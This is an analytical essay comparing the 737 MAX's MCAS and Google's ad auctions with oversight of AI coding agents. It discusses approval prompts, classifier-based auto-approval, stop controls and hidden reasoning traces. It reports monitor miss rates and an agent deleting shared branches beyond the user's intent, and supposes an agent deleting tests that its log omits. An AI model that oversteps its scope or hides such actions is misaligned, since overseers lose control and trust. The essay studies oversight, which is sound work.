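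Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told Congress that the manual was meant to contain what pilots needed to fly the plane, without the details of every system. That is a sensible principle, since nobody can use a manual that describes all the software. Boeing also said it had repeatedly told regulators and customers about MCAS, and a 2014 presentation to Southwest Airlines did include two slides on it.

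The minutes record a different reason. Boeing wanted pilots to move from the older 737 to the MAX without simulator training, and had agreed to pay Southwest $1 million per plane if the airline's pilots could not fly the two models interchangeably. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and its tone is harsh, but on this point it relies on Boeing's own records.

The omission made the fault harder to recognise. Speed Trim moves the stabiliser by itself on ordinary flights, so pilots are used to seeing it move. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigation agency, notes that a crew who had never heard of MCAS might mistake its movements for Speed Trim.

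A crew could, however, stop MCAS without knowing about it. The day before the Lion Air crash, the same plane had the same fault with a different crew. A third pilot in the cockpit saw what was happening and told them to cut the power to the stabiliser's motor. They flew on to Jakarta using the hand wheel, according to the Indonesian findings quoted by AirInsight. The captain then reported several warnings to the maintenance staff but did not mention the switches that had saved the plane, as the Anchorage Daily News (2019) recounted. The next crew did not have this information or the third pilot's help.

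### How quickly pilots were supposed to react

Boeing assumed that a crew would respond correctly to an MCAS fault within three seconds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). The House committee gives the figure as four seconds. Both figures are based on FAA guidance about how fast pilots react to a runaway stabiliser, a fault in which the tail keeps moving by itself. An international panel that reviewed the MAX's certification found no studies supporting that guidance.

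Boeing also had reason to doubt it. In simulator tests in 2012, one test pilot, helped by good teamwork, reacted in about four seconds. Another took more than ten and judged the result "catastrophic". An engineer asked colleagues whether they should assume that some pilots would be too slow. Boeing repeated the ten-second finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the committee found no sign that it ever told the FAA. Two pilots are a tiny sample, and they were flying an unusually demanding turn. But the airline crews also faced false warnings about speed, altitude and stalling, set off by a bad sensor, which the test pilots did not. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Boeing had never tested how pilots would cope with all of these at once.

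Two indicators might have helped. Boeing considered a light that would come on if MCAS failed to activate. It would not have detected MCAS activating when it shouldn't, but pilots would at least have learned that the system existed. Boeing dropped the idea, saying the existing Speed Trim warning light served the same purpose. The MAX was also supposed to warn pilots when its two sensors disagreed. Because of a software error, that warning did not work on more than 80% of the planes, including those of both airlines, and Boeing had known about the error since 2017. The Seattle Times lists this failure among the problems that led to the crashes, though neither Boeing nor the FAA considered the warning critical to safety.

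### The cutout switches

The last defence was a pair of switches between the pilots' seats, present on both the 737 NG and the MAX. *Boeing altered key switches in 737 Max cockpit* (Baker and Gates, 2019) found from flight manuals that Boeing had changed what the switches did on the MAX.

| | 737 NG | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Left switch turns off | The pilots' electric thumb switches | All electric trim |
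| Right switch turns off | Automatic trim only | All electric trim |
| What pilots can still use after flipping only the right switch | Thumb switches and hand wheel | Hand wheel |

On the MAX, pilots could no longer use these switches to stop MCAS without also losing the thumb switches they normally used. The FAA's list of differences between the two models mentioned only the new labels.

Boeing said the new wiring matched pilots' training, because its procedure for a runaway stabiliser had always told them to flip both switches. Doug Moss, an aviation consultant and former airline pilot, defended the simpler design, saying that someone pulling on the column with 80 to 100 pounds of force needs an instinctive action and is in no state to troubleshoot. A veteran 737 test pilot and a spokesman for American Airlines' pilots could not think of any procedure that used only one switch.

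The Ethiopian crash showed what losing that option can lead to. The crew had been warned by then. Boeing sent airlines a bulletin with the procedure to follow eight days after the Lion Air crash, and named MCAS in a message four days later. In a passage quoted by AirInsight, Ethiopia's investigators still blamed Boeing for leaving MCAS out of the manuals. The NTSB called this misleading because airlines had received the information four months before the Ethiopian crash. The investigators also concluded that the pilots knew about the instructions, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*.

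The pilots appear to have flipped the switches as instructed and then found the hand wheel too hard to turn. The engines were still at takeoff thrust, and the faster a plane flies, the harder the air pushes on its tail. The pilots then seem to have turned the electric trim back on, which also reactivated MCAS, and MCAS put the plane into its final dive.

Peter Lemme, a former Boeing flight-controls engineer, had "no doubt" that the old switches would have saved the crew. With those switches, Boeing could have told pilots after the Lion Air crash to flip only the right-hand one and keep using their thumb switches. His claim is plausible but less certain than he suggests. According to AIN (2022), the NTSB argued that the crew could have kept the forces manageable on the MAX too, by using electric trim to raise the nose before cutting power to it. Boeing's checklist suggested this, but only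 at the bottom.

Crews therefore still had a way to recover the MAX, but they had to take the steps in the right order with alarms sounding and the ground close. With the old wiring, the order would have mattered much less. I would count the change as a reduction in control, even though no procedure had used the lost option, because the hand wheel did not fully replace it at high speed.

 

### Why pulling back did not stop MCAS

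When a plane's nose drops, pilots instinctively pull back on the column. On earlier 737s this also switched off key automatic controls, according to HeraldNet, but on the MAX it did not stop MCAS. This was because Boeing had added MCAS for manoeuvres in which the pilot is already pulling back and the nose is high. If pulling back had switched MCAS off, it would have stopped working when Boeing wanted it to work.

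This meant the software could not distinguish a pilot pulling back during a steep turn, when MCAS was supposed to help, from one pulling back because MCAS was wrongly forcing the nose down. It also did not treat the pilots' use of the thumb switches as a sign that they disagreed. On the Lion Air flight, the pilots repeatedly brought the nose up, and MCAS kept pushing it back down. Investigators found in a simulator that the column became too heavy to move after two uncorrected MCAS activations.

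Boeing resolved the conflict by redesigning MCAS so that it still works in steep turns but leaves pilots enough control if it activates wrongly. MCAS now acts only if both sensors agree, and only once in response to a false reading. Boeing also limited its force so that pilots can always overcome it with the control column. In January 2020, Boeing recommended the simulator training it had tried to avoid.

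### Approval prompts for AI agents

Approval prompts should avoid much of this trouble because they come before the action. In its default mode, Codex can read files, edit files in a chosen folder, and run commands within those limits. If the payroll company's agent asks to do something else, such as connect to an outside website, the developer can refuse, approve it once, or approve that type of action for the rest of the session.

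Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of approval prompts. By August 2026, the company put the figure at 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and took this as a sign that many people were clicking without reading.

The approval rate alone is weak evidence for that. Most requests are harmless, so someone who read every one carefully might also approve 97% of them. In a more informative experiment, commissioned by Anthropic, a research firm paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with an agent, and at one point replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

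Fatigue explains only part of the problem, since even fresh testers missed five out of six. They may have cared less than they would have about their own code, because nothing they valued was at risk. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which supported a change it wanted to make. But even if developers did three times as well on their own projects, they would still miss more than half.

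Claude Code users are more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those the agent presents before starting work. Many of these rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, but a plan is written in terms of what developers want, so they may find it easier to judge than a single command.

Many users also avoid permission prompts. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own staff's Codex setups allowed every command beginning with "python", which can run almost any code. A stricter prompt can therefore reduce a user's protection if it annoys them into turning prompts off.

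### A second agent as the approver

In April 2026 OpenAI released Auto-review, a Codex mode in which a second agent answers these requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) explains that the reviewer considers what the user asked for, the security policy and the likely effects of the action. If it refuses, it gives its reasons to the main agent, which can then look for a safer method.

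Of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, Codex carried out 9,280 inside its sandbox, where no approval was necessary. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The main agent found another way forward in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Under manual approval, the user would have received all 720 requests.

Anthropic's version, auto mode, uses a classifier that first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and reasons at length only about actions it is inclined to block. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot talk it into approving something. The two companies published these error rates:

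| | Auto-review (OpenAI) | Auto mode (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable actions blocked | 0.9% of requests that users had approved | 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions |
| Actions beyond what the user wanted, but allowed | 9.7% of invented cases | 17% of 52 real cases |
| Dangerous commands allowed in the experiment with testers | Not tested | 11% |

The table can't show which product is safer, because the companies used different cases. Real examples may be harder than invented ones, and there are only 52 of them, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. OpenAI's reviewer may also have been right about some of the requests it blocked, since users approve things they shouldn't.

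In the experiment with testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. This is the best evidence for automated approval, at least compared with how these testers answered prompts.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence because people chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

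### What the user still decides

With automated approval, users make fewer decisions about individual commands, and their original request matters more. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old versions of some code), and the agent began deleting copies on a shared server when the user may have meant only the local ones. A payroll developer who writes "clean up the tests" may likewise seem to have approved deleting them.

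Users and administrators can also set rules in advance. Anthropic's customers can tell the classifier which systems to trust, add actions for it to block and make exceptions, but Anthropic writes the rest of the classifier's instructions. OpenAI publishes the code for Auto-review, so the payroll company can at least see how it works. Both companies built the reviewer as well as the agent, so a customer who wants an independent check has to add one.

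On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had never chosen a mode received a notice, and those with a fixed default kept it. Manual approval is still available, unlike the separate switches on the 737 MAX. Anyone can switch back to it with a keyboard shortcut, and an administrator can turn auto mode off for a whole organisation, but neither step turns off the agent.

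This change probably improves safety for most users, but it could reduce it for someone who actually reads each request. Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for such people, and still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. The payroll company could reasonably use auto mode for test code and turn it off on the machines that can issue payments.

Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI also warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security and reviews only requests to leave the sandbox. An agent that deletes the wrong file inside its permitted folder therefore does not trigger a review. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using auto mode in isolated environments when the feature was first released, because the classifier might still allow some risky actions.

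### Who can stop a running agent

Claude Code and Codex both limit how many times an agent can keep attempting blocked actions. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or ends the process if no user is available. Codex halts after repeated refusals. MCAS had no such limit and kept pushing the nose down however often the pilots corrected it.

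Vendors also have their own stop controls. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That does not include the time someone takes to notice the problem. An agent that issues a command every two seconds could still issue 17 more before it stopped.

Customers have controls on a smaller scale. A developer can interrupt the session on their own screen, and an administrator can keep Codex inside its sandbox or block certain websites. These limits help prevent harm, but they don't give customers a quick way to stop 50 agents already working on different machines.

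In an emergency, the payroll company could block its network's connection to OpenAI. Local Codex agents would then receive no further instructions, because the model runs on OpenAI's servers. But everyone at the company would also lose ChatGPT, and commands that had already started would keep running. Like the switches on the MAX, the block would stop the fault but also disable useful tools.

A central stop that covered only the company's own agents would be more useful, especially because the customer will often notice a fault first. OpenAI may detect an agent attacking another computer, but it can't know that a warehouse worker in Ohio is owed eight hours of overtime. The payroll company does know, and it may have only minutes to act before the payments go out.

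## Why vendors reduce controls and visibility

A vendor may remove a control because customers used it in ways that cost the vendor money, or because hardly anyone used it. It can be hard for outsiders to tell which. Courts and investigators have published internal records from Google and Boeing, but most of the evidence about AI vendors comes from their own announcements. Revenue is the best-documented motive partly because antitrust lawyers searched for evidence of it.

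### Revenue

Google sells ad space by auction, so it usually earns more when more advertisers bid. In a simple second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Advertisers can safely bid what a click is worth to them, because their bid determines whether they win but not what they pay.

Suppose a click is worth somewhere between $0 and $1 to each of *n* advertisers, with every amount equally likely. The seller's expected revenue is the average second-highest value, which is (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1). Two advertisers bring in 33 cents on average and three bring in 50 cents.

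Looser matching tends to add advertisers who care less about the search. Suppose the click is worth at most 50 cents to the third advertiser. The price exceeds an amount *x* whenever at least two of the three advertisers' values exceed *x*. Adding up that probability over all values of *x* gives an average price of 1/3 + 1/16 of a dollar, or about 40 cents. The third advertiser wins one auction in twelve but sets the price in one in three.

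| Advertisers in the auction | Seller's revenue | Profit of the first two together | Profit of the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal advertisers | $0.33 | $0.33 | None |
| A third equal advertiser joins | $0.50 | $0.17 | $0.08 |
| A third joins who values the click half as much and bids accordingly | $0.40 | $0.27 | $0.01 |
| The same third advertiser bids twice what the click is worth | $0.50 | $0.17 | −$0.04 |

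In every case, the seller's extra revenue equals what the first two advertisers lose. The last row comes closest to forced matching. The flower shop chose its bid for "roses", and Google applies that bid to a search worth half as much to the shop. The shop loses money until it notices and either lowers its bid or blocks the search, and it takes longer to notice when the search query report is missing rows.

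The example leaves out a lot. Google takes into account how likely people are to click, so a badly matched ad needs a higher bid to win. Google also sets minimum prices. With a minimum of 50 cents, the first two advertisers alone would bring in about 42 cents on average, and the weaker third one would add nothing. But Google would have to know the right minimum for each search.

Advertisers also have limited budgets, so money spent on a poor match can't go to a better one. *To Broad-Match or Not to Broad-Match* (2008) showed that when budgets are limited, the same broad match can raise or lower the search engine's revenue, depending on how advertisers respond, even though it brings in more bidders.

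### Google's pricing experiments

The auction Google actually runs gives it other ways to raise prices. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Google ranks ads by the bid multiplied by the predicted chance of a click, minus an allowance for the ad's effect on people's future interest in ads. One technique, called squashing, raises prices by artificially increasing the runner-up's predicted chance of a click.

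Suppose two florists each bid $2, and Google predicts that 20% of people would click the first ad and 10% the second. Ignoring the allowance, the first florist needs to pay only about $1 a click to stay ahead. If Google raises its prediction for the second ad to 15%, the first florist has to pay about $1.50, even though the bids and the order of the ads haven't changed.

Google tested how much of such an increase would last. For six weeks in 2017, it charged 15% of advertisers much higher prices for "formats", the extra links and text in an ad. Half of the initial revenue gain remained after advertisers responded, and a study of squashing that year found that roughly the same share remained.

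In 2019 Google introduced a method that occasionally swaps the scores of the top two ads at random, so advertisers have to bid more to be sure of first place. Based on tests, Google predicted that this would raise the top ad's cost per click by 5.91% on computers and tablets and 4.85% on phones, and expected 40% to 50% of the gain to last.

In internal documents, Google discussed how large a price increase advertisers would notice. One document described a 10% rise as "safe" because it fell within the usual weekly "noise". Another noted that half of advertisers already saw their costs change by 10% or more from week to week, and a commenter judged 15% "probably an acceptable level of change". For searches for a particular website, Google planned to spread a very large increase over 18 months.

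An advertiser could detect a sudden, permanent 10% rise by comparing averages from several months before and after it, because the weekly fluctuations would partly cancel out. A gradual increase is much harder to detect this way. In either case, the advertiser couldn't tell from the averages whether Google, a competitor or the season was responsible.

Google also worried that if it told advertisers about the experiment, they would "attempt to game us and convince us to abandon" it, according to one document. In its research, Google found that advertisers attributed 85% of price changes to themselves, competition and the season.

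Some of this has an innocent explanation. People who know they are in an experiment behave differently, so researchers often don't tell them. A slow rollout gives advertisers time to adjust and lets Google stop if something goes wrong, as Google noted in its documents. Google also believed that formats were worth more to advertisers than it had been charging.

Google's explanation for squashing is less convincing. Google executive Jerry Dischler testified that the main aim was to help smaller advertisers reach the top position. But after the change, Google showed the same ads on about 95% of searches, and it judged squashing by whether revenue rose.

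These records show that Google studied how advertisers explained rising costs and knew that most blamed something else, so it had a financial reason not to make the causes easier to see. Because the records concern prices, they do not prove that Google shortened the search query report or ended the 2014 opt-out to make money.

### When less control makes a better market

Economists have identified reasons for limiting advertisers' choices that don't depend on misleading anyone. Levin and Milgrom (2009), in *Online Advertising*, use "conflation" to mean treating similar but distinct products as identical. In the early nineteenth century, for example, buyers inspected samples of wheat before agreeing on a price. Standard grades later allowed railways to mix many farmers' crops and made wheat easier to trade.

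Selling ad spaces separately creates a similar problem. A seller that auctions ten spaces one by one needs 20 bids to have two competitors for each. If advertisers bid for the ten as a group, 11 serious bids are enough for nearly full competition. Levin and Milgrom cite Facebook's suggested prices of 3 to 13 cents a click for reaching economics students at Harvard, while ads aimed at all Harvard graduates cost 54 to 71 cents. The narrower group may have been less valuable, but few advertisers were competing for it.

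Information has the same effect as choice. *Selling Impressions* (Bergemann, Heumann and Morris, 2021) considers a website that decides how much to tell advertisers about its visitors. More information produces better matches, but it also reduces competition for each visitor and lets advertisers keep more of the benefit. The website may therefore earn more by revealing less, even though some ads then reach the wrong people.

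Levin and Milgrom's argument supports offering broad groups, but not necessarily removing narrow ones. In their account, advertisers decide how much leeway to give the search engine, and some allow broad matching because they believe Google can find relevant searches. Wheat grading also shows a risk of grouping, because once grades existed, traders mixed grain so that a load only just met the standard. An advertiser who pays for "exact match" and gets synonyms may feel similarly cheated.

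*Search Design and Broad Matching* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2015) provides better theoretical support for compulsory matching. It considers people who can't describe exactly what they want, such as someone who remembers a melody but not its composer and searches for "classical music". If 80% of these people want a piece by Mozart and 20% want one by Stravinsky, the search engine should not show only Mozart, because the people looking for Stravinsky would never find their piece.

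The mix that minimises total search time is proportional to the square roots of the two shares. The square root of 0.8 is twice that of 0.2, so two-thirds of the results should be by Mozart and one-third by Stravinsky. Under certain conditions on how popular each product is and how similar its buyers' searches are, an auction with built-in broad matching produces this mix. The search engine also captures the entire benefit.

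Compulsory matching can thus help people find what they want while leaving advertisers no better off. But the sellers in this model know the matching rule when they bid, while Google's advertisers often learn what it covers only from their reports. Eliaz and Spiegler also caution that their model does not faithfully represent real search engines.

Amaldoss, Jerath and Sayedi (2016), in *Keyword Management Costs and “Broad Match” in Sponsored Search Advertising*, include the work of managing keywords. In their model, an advertiser can bid for itself, which takes effort, or let the search engine bid on its behalf, which is free but less accurate. Suppose a click is worth up to $1 to each of two advertisers, and bidding for themselves costs them 5 cents of effort per auction. Their formulas then give these results:

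| | Each advertiser's profit | Search engine's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Broad match is not available | 7.2 cents | 36.9 cents |
| Both use a perfectly accurate broad match | 8.3 cents | 41.7 cents |
| Both use a broad match that misjudges values by up to 30 cents | 6.9 cents | More than 41.7 cents |

In the last row, both advertisers would be better off if broad match did not exist, but neither would gain by giving it up alone. An advertiser that went back to bidding for itself would have to do the work again while facing the same competition and a higher minimum price. Its profit would fall to 6.0 cents.

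The search engine has no reason to make broad match more accurate than it needs to be for advertisers to use it. The search engine can collect a higher price when it overestimates what a click is worth, and it loses nothing when it underestimates a value that was already below the minimum price.

Advertisers in this model can still choose exact match, so the search engine has to keep broad match reasonably accurate. That pressure probably weakened when Google removed the opt-out and exact match became looser. In the model, broad match helps advertisers with high management costs and hurts those with low ones, who lose their advantage. That would fit with Amazon and other large advertisers opting out.

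Jerath was later the government's expert witness, but the article appeared online in 2015, five years before the case began, so he did not develop the argument for the trial.

### Secrecy from rivals

Another commercial reason for AI vendors to hide a model's reasoning is to prevent distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the vendor's outputs. Willison suspected this was why OpenAI hid o1's reasoning. The full reasoning gives the rival's model a worked solution to each problem, while answers alone leave it to work out the steps. Vendors can withhold many of those steps by showing only a summary, or all of them by encrypting the reasoning.

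Vendors can't easily tell which customers are collecting traces to copy their models, so the simplest defence is to hide the traces from everyone. Preventing copying is also a legitimate aim, because a company has less reason to spend heavily on a better model if competitors can cheaply copy it.

Willison also identified an innocent explanation unrelated to rivals. OpenAI wanted the model to reason about its safety rules without showing users intermediate steps that might break them. For instance, a model might write down how to make a poison while deciding not to answer a question about it, and publishing that trace would show users the information the model had decided to withhold.

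The risk of distillation explains some reductions much better than others. Raw reasoning is valuable training material. The encrypted instructions that Codex gives its subagents may be too, since they show how a strong model divides up a task. But the names of the files that Claude Code opened would be almost useless to a rival, so secrecy doesn't explain why Anthropic replaced them with a count.

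How much protection vendors gain is unclear. In the experiments Kambhampati described, models learned about as well from false reasoning as from carefully checked reasoning. If that holds more generally, rivals may need a leading model's exact steps less than vendors fear. Vendors would know more from their own tests, but they have an interest in exaggerating the danger.

### Support and computing costs

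Keeping a control can take programming, customer support and computing power, though outsiders rarely learn how much. Sometimes a design that reduces this work for the vendor also helps customers. Google preferred a second-price auction partly because it gives advertisers less reason to keep changing their bids, which saves them effort and leaves Google's system with fewer changes to process.

Cost and self-interest are hard to separate as a vendor's motives, as shown by auction-time bidding in SA360, Google's program for managing ads on several search engines. This feature adjusts an advertiser's bid in each auction instead of a few times a day. Google took two to three years to add it for its own ads, which suggests that the work was difficult.

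In the summer of 2019 Microsoft asked for the same feature for its ads. Google gave priority to other work, including a complete overhaul of the program, and the feature was still missing when the case came to trial in 2023. The court held that the states suing Google had not proved that the delay harmed competition. Google may have had more urgent work, but it also benefited if its own ads were easier to manage than Microsoft's.

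Vendors can also overstate how much work it takes to keep customers informed. When the government asked the court to make Google disclose changes to its auctions, Google's expert Mark Israel objected that Google would have to report every one. Jerath answered with Dischler's figures in *Rebuttal Testimony of Prof. Kinshuk Jerath, Ph.D*. Google runs about 1,000 experiments a year on the quality of its search ads. About 20% relate to the auction, and Google launches only a fraction of those. If it launched a quarter of the auction-related experiments, it would have to write about one notice a week.

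### Simplicity and automation

Many customers are happy to give up control when automation works well. By September 2019, 80% of the advertisers who could use auction-time bidding for Google's ads in SA360 had adopted it, and according to Google's records, it raised return on investment by 15% to 30%. With that gain, a shop that had made 40 cents of profit per advertising dollar would make 46 to 52 cents.

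The average may be lower for advertisers who didn't choose the feature, since those who expected to benefit had the most reason to adopt it. But a person could not do this job by hand, because each auction takes a fraction of a second. People also can't foresee every search. Amaldoss and colleagues cite Google as saying that roughly 20% of each day's searches are ones it had not seen in the previous 90 days. An advertiser who relied entirely on a fixed list of searches would miss many customers.

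Israel argued that advertisers need less control over keyword matching as they turn to automated bidding. Jerath replied that matching selects the auctions and automated bidding sets the price, so one does not replace the other. Israel has a point when the system can measure results. If a shop's clicks from searches for "newborn clothes" never lead to sales, automated bidding should learn to offer very little for them. But the shop pays for the clicks the system learns from. A shop that already knows it doesn't sell baby clothes could avoid that expense with a strict match.

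Auction-time bidding also became popular while advertisers could still choose other ways to bid, so its success is no reason to remove the alternatives.

### Privacy, gaming and avoided training

Privacy is a more convincing explanation for a reduction when the vendor also limits its own use of the data. Google removed rare searches from advertisers' reports while keeping, according to the court, 18 months of a person's search history by default. The privacy explanation could still be true, because Google needs past searches to improve its results, and giving data to thousands of advertisers creates risks that storing it internally does not. But the change did not reduce what Google itself knew about people, so it protected them only from advertisers.

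Vendors also hide information to stop customers from exploiting it. Levin and Milgrom tell a story, which they say may be invented, about a proposed contract between McDonald's and Yahoo. Yahoo would have shown ads for Happy Meals when the sun was shining or the stock market was up, leaving other days to competitors. Preventing one advertiser from picking the best opportunities may protect the others, who would otherwise pay for what remains.

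Google's worry that advertisers would "game" its pricing experiments was different, because advertisers who lower their bids or complain when prices rise are behaving as customers normally do. Their reactions could spoil an experiment, which is a reason to keep it secret while it runs, but not to keep quiet about a permanent price increase afterwards.

Boeing is the best-documented case of a vendor wanting to avoid training and regulation. Its staff expected more of both if they presented MCAS as a new function. Keeping a new plane similar to an old one can help pilots who fly both, since they may confuse different procedures, but only if the planes behave alike. Leaving MCAS out of the manual only made them appear to. An AI vendor might similarly avoid labelling a change as important because customers would then have to test the product again. Without internal records, outsiders can only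 guess how often this happens.

### Why honest vendors don't always reveal more

A vendor with good logs and detailed reports should want to advertise them, so customers should be suspicious of a vendor that says nothing about its own. Grossman (1981) argued in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* that this suspicion can force even a monopolist to reveal everything.

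In his example, a seller offers apples in boxes that hold up to 100, and may stay silent about the number in a box but may not lie. If the seller labels a box "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". If there is no label, the buyer assumes the box is empty. Every seller with at least one apple therefore does best by giving the exact number.

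*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reached the same result for a salesman who can hide facts but not misstate them. Both arguments require a buyer who can check what the seller discloses, and Milgrom's buyer can also tell when the salesman is holding something back. The payroll company can check whether an agent produces a log, but it can't easily check whether the log leaves out an important event.

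Milgrom also considered buyers who can absorb only a few facts, to whom the salesman may report only the most favourable ones. A vendor with 50 facts about its agent could list only the five most favourable on its sales page, and an overseer might not think to ask whether subagents' instructions are readable.

A vendor's silence proves that its product is poor only if disclosure also has few drawbacks. Labelling a box of apples costs almost nothing, but publishing raw reasoning may help competitors, and publishing rare searches may expose private information. Because of these risks, a vendor with a good product may stay silent too.

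Buyers may also be less suspicious than the theory assumes. An article on the economics research website VoxEU describes experiments at New York University and Harvard Business School. One player saw a number and decided whether to reveal it, but could not lie about it. The other player then guessed the number. The first player earned more when the guess was high, and the second earned more when it was accurate.

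In theory, the first player should reveal every number except perhaps the lowest. In practice, players with low numbers often kept quiet, and the guessers guessed too high because they did not treat silence as bad news. Telling the guessers how often players had disclosed each number improved their guesses and led to more disclosure, though still not to full disclosure.

The experiments used a simple game, and a company's purchasing department may be more careful. But Google's finding about price shifts suggests a similar result, since advertisers with real money at stake seldom suspected the company that ran the auction.

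The theory also fits withdrawn features less well than new products, because Grossman's buyers see the label before they decide whether to pay. A company that has already built its work around a product may not notice that the vendor has shortened a report until it needs the missing part, and leaving may then be expensive.

Grossman also suggested that sellers whose quality buyers can't check could offer a warranty against results that buyers can observe. Google could, for example, stop charging for clicks from searches that it refuses to list. An AI vendor could pay for damage its agent causes. This is harder when the customer's careless instructions may have contributed to the damage, because Grossman's argument assumes that the chance of failure depends only on the seller's quality.

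### Whether customers can punish a vendor by leaving

Google had little reason to fear that advertisers would leave. In 2020 it handled nearly 90% of US searches, while Microsoft's Bing handled about 6%. The court concluded that the only apparent limits on Google's pricing were "potential advertiser outcry and bad publicity" (quoted in The Current's *3 details advertisers need to know about the Google search ruling*). Google executive Prabhakar Raghavan asked colleagues why their pricing discussion involved only Google and the advertiser, when competitors were also in the market.

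Advertisers did have some influence through controls inside the product. When Google planned higher prices for formats, it should not launch them if it expected many advertisers to opt out of formats, according to an internal presentation. Google monitored opt-outs and raised prices when it didn't see many. The random swapping that replaced format pricing had no opt-out. Customers who can't realistically leave a monopolist can therefore still put pressure on it by opting out of a feature, but they lose that influence when the feature becomes compulsory.

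Developers can leave a coding agent much more easily than advertisers can leave Google. A programmer working alone can install a competing agent in minutes. The payroll company might also need weeks to rewrite its permission rules, hooks and standing instructions and to test the new agent on its own software, but it would not lose access to most of its customers, as an advertiser leaving Google would.

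So far, competition seems to help when many users notice a change and dislike it. OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days, and Anthropic quickly gave Claude Code users a way to keep file names on screen. Both companies acted after public complaints, but it is unclear whether they were more worried about losing customers or about bad publicity.

Competition has done less for people who want to read the instructions Codex agents send each other. They are probably a small share of users, and most will miss the text only after something goes wrong. An agent's speed, price and ability to finish a task affect users every working day, so a vendor can lose more customers by falling behind on those than by encrypting part of a log.

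Leaving also helps only if someone else offers what the customer has lost. Some SA360 advertisers, including Home Depot, used other tools for their Microsoft ads because they wanted auction-time bidding there. But a company that wants a model's raw reasoning can't get it by moving from OpenAI to Anthropic or Google, so it has to use an open-weight model.

Competition can even make vendors more secretive. A vendor with several close rivals has a strong reason to hide its model's reasoning, because those rivals could use it for distillation. If all the leading vendors do the same, customers can have many products to choose from and still be unable to buy the visibility they want.

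## What overseers lose when they see and control less

Customers lose little when a vendor hides information they would never have used. Economic theory specifies precisely when an extra piece of information has value, but people may not use it even then. In experiments, they often overlook clearly visible mistakes.

### When an extra signal has value

*Moral hazard and observability* (Holmström, 1979) studies an employer who can see a worker's results but not the worker's effort. Results also depend on luck, so a worker paid only for results bears risks unrelated to effort. An extra signal, such as a supervisor's report, may help the employer tell effort from luck.

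Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, gave a simpler version in which the worker either works hard or slacks. With an extra signal, the best contract that gets the worker to work hard satisfies

1/*u*′(*s*) = *λ* + *μ*(1 − *g*/*h*).

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *s* | The worker's pay, which can depend on the result *x* and the extra signal *y* |
| *u*′(*s*) | What one more dollar is worth to the worker at that level of pay. It falls as pay rises, so the left side of the equation rises with pay |
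| *h* | How likely this combination of *x* and *y* is if the worker works hard |
| *g* | How likely the same combination is if the worker slacks |
| *λ* | A positive number that sets the general level of pay, high enough for the worker to take the job |
| *μ* | A positive number that sets how strongly pay must respond to the evidence to make hard work worthwhile |

Suppose the left side is the square root of the pay, *λ* is 10 and *μ* is 4. The worker gets $100 if the evidence is equally likely after hard work and after slacking, $144 if it is twice as likely after hard work, and $36 if it is twice as likely after slacking.

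The signal *y* affects pay only through the ratio *g*/*h*. If, for a given result *x*, the ratio is the same whatever *y* is, the signal is worthless. Otherwise the employer can use it to write a contract that leaves both sides better off. An extra signal therefore has value if and only if it adds information about the worker's behaviour beyond what the result provides.

In home insurance, the size of a loss can be a worthless signal. Suppose good locks make a burglary less likely but don't affect how much a burglar takes. A burglary is then some evidence that the customer was careless, but the size of the loss adds no further evidence. Under the best policy, the customer pays a fixed amount after any burglary and the insurer covers the rest.

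Information about luck can be as useful as information about effort. In another of Holmström's examples, a repairman's effort affects how long a machine runs before it breaks down. With the numbers he chose, a repairman whose effort nobody can see works half as hard as one whose effort the owner can see. The owner can write a better contract if they can find out whether each breakdown came from a part the repairman could not control.

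Even a very noisy signal has some value in this model, because the employer can give it a small weight. But the signal is free to collect and use in the model, and the result doesn't tell us how much any signal is worth. According to *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, the original result also depends on a mathematical shortcut that compares only neighbouring levels of effort. If the worker is tempted to put in much less effort, a signal that detects slightly lower effort may not help.

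### Customers who can't set the pay

The payroll company can't dock a coding agent's wages, but it can correct the agent's instructions, switch to another vendor or sue. The same ratio still determines how much a piece of evidence should change the company's estimate that the agent was careless. Suppose the agent is careless in one task in ten, and its log shows deleted tests in 30% of careless tasks and 1% of careful ones. After seeing a deletion, the company should raise its estimate from 10% to about 77%. A log that omits deletions would leave the estimate at 10%.

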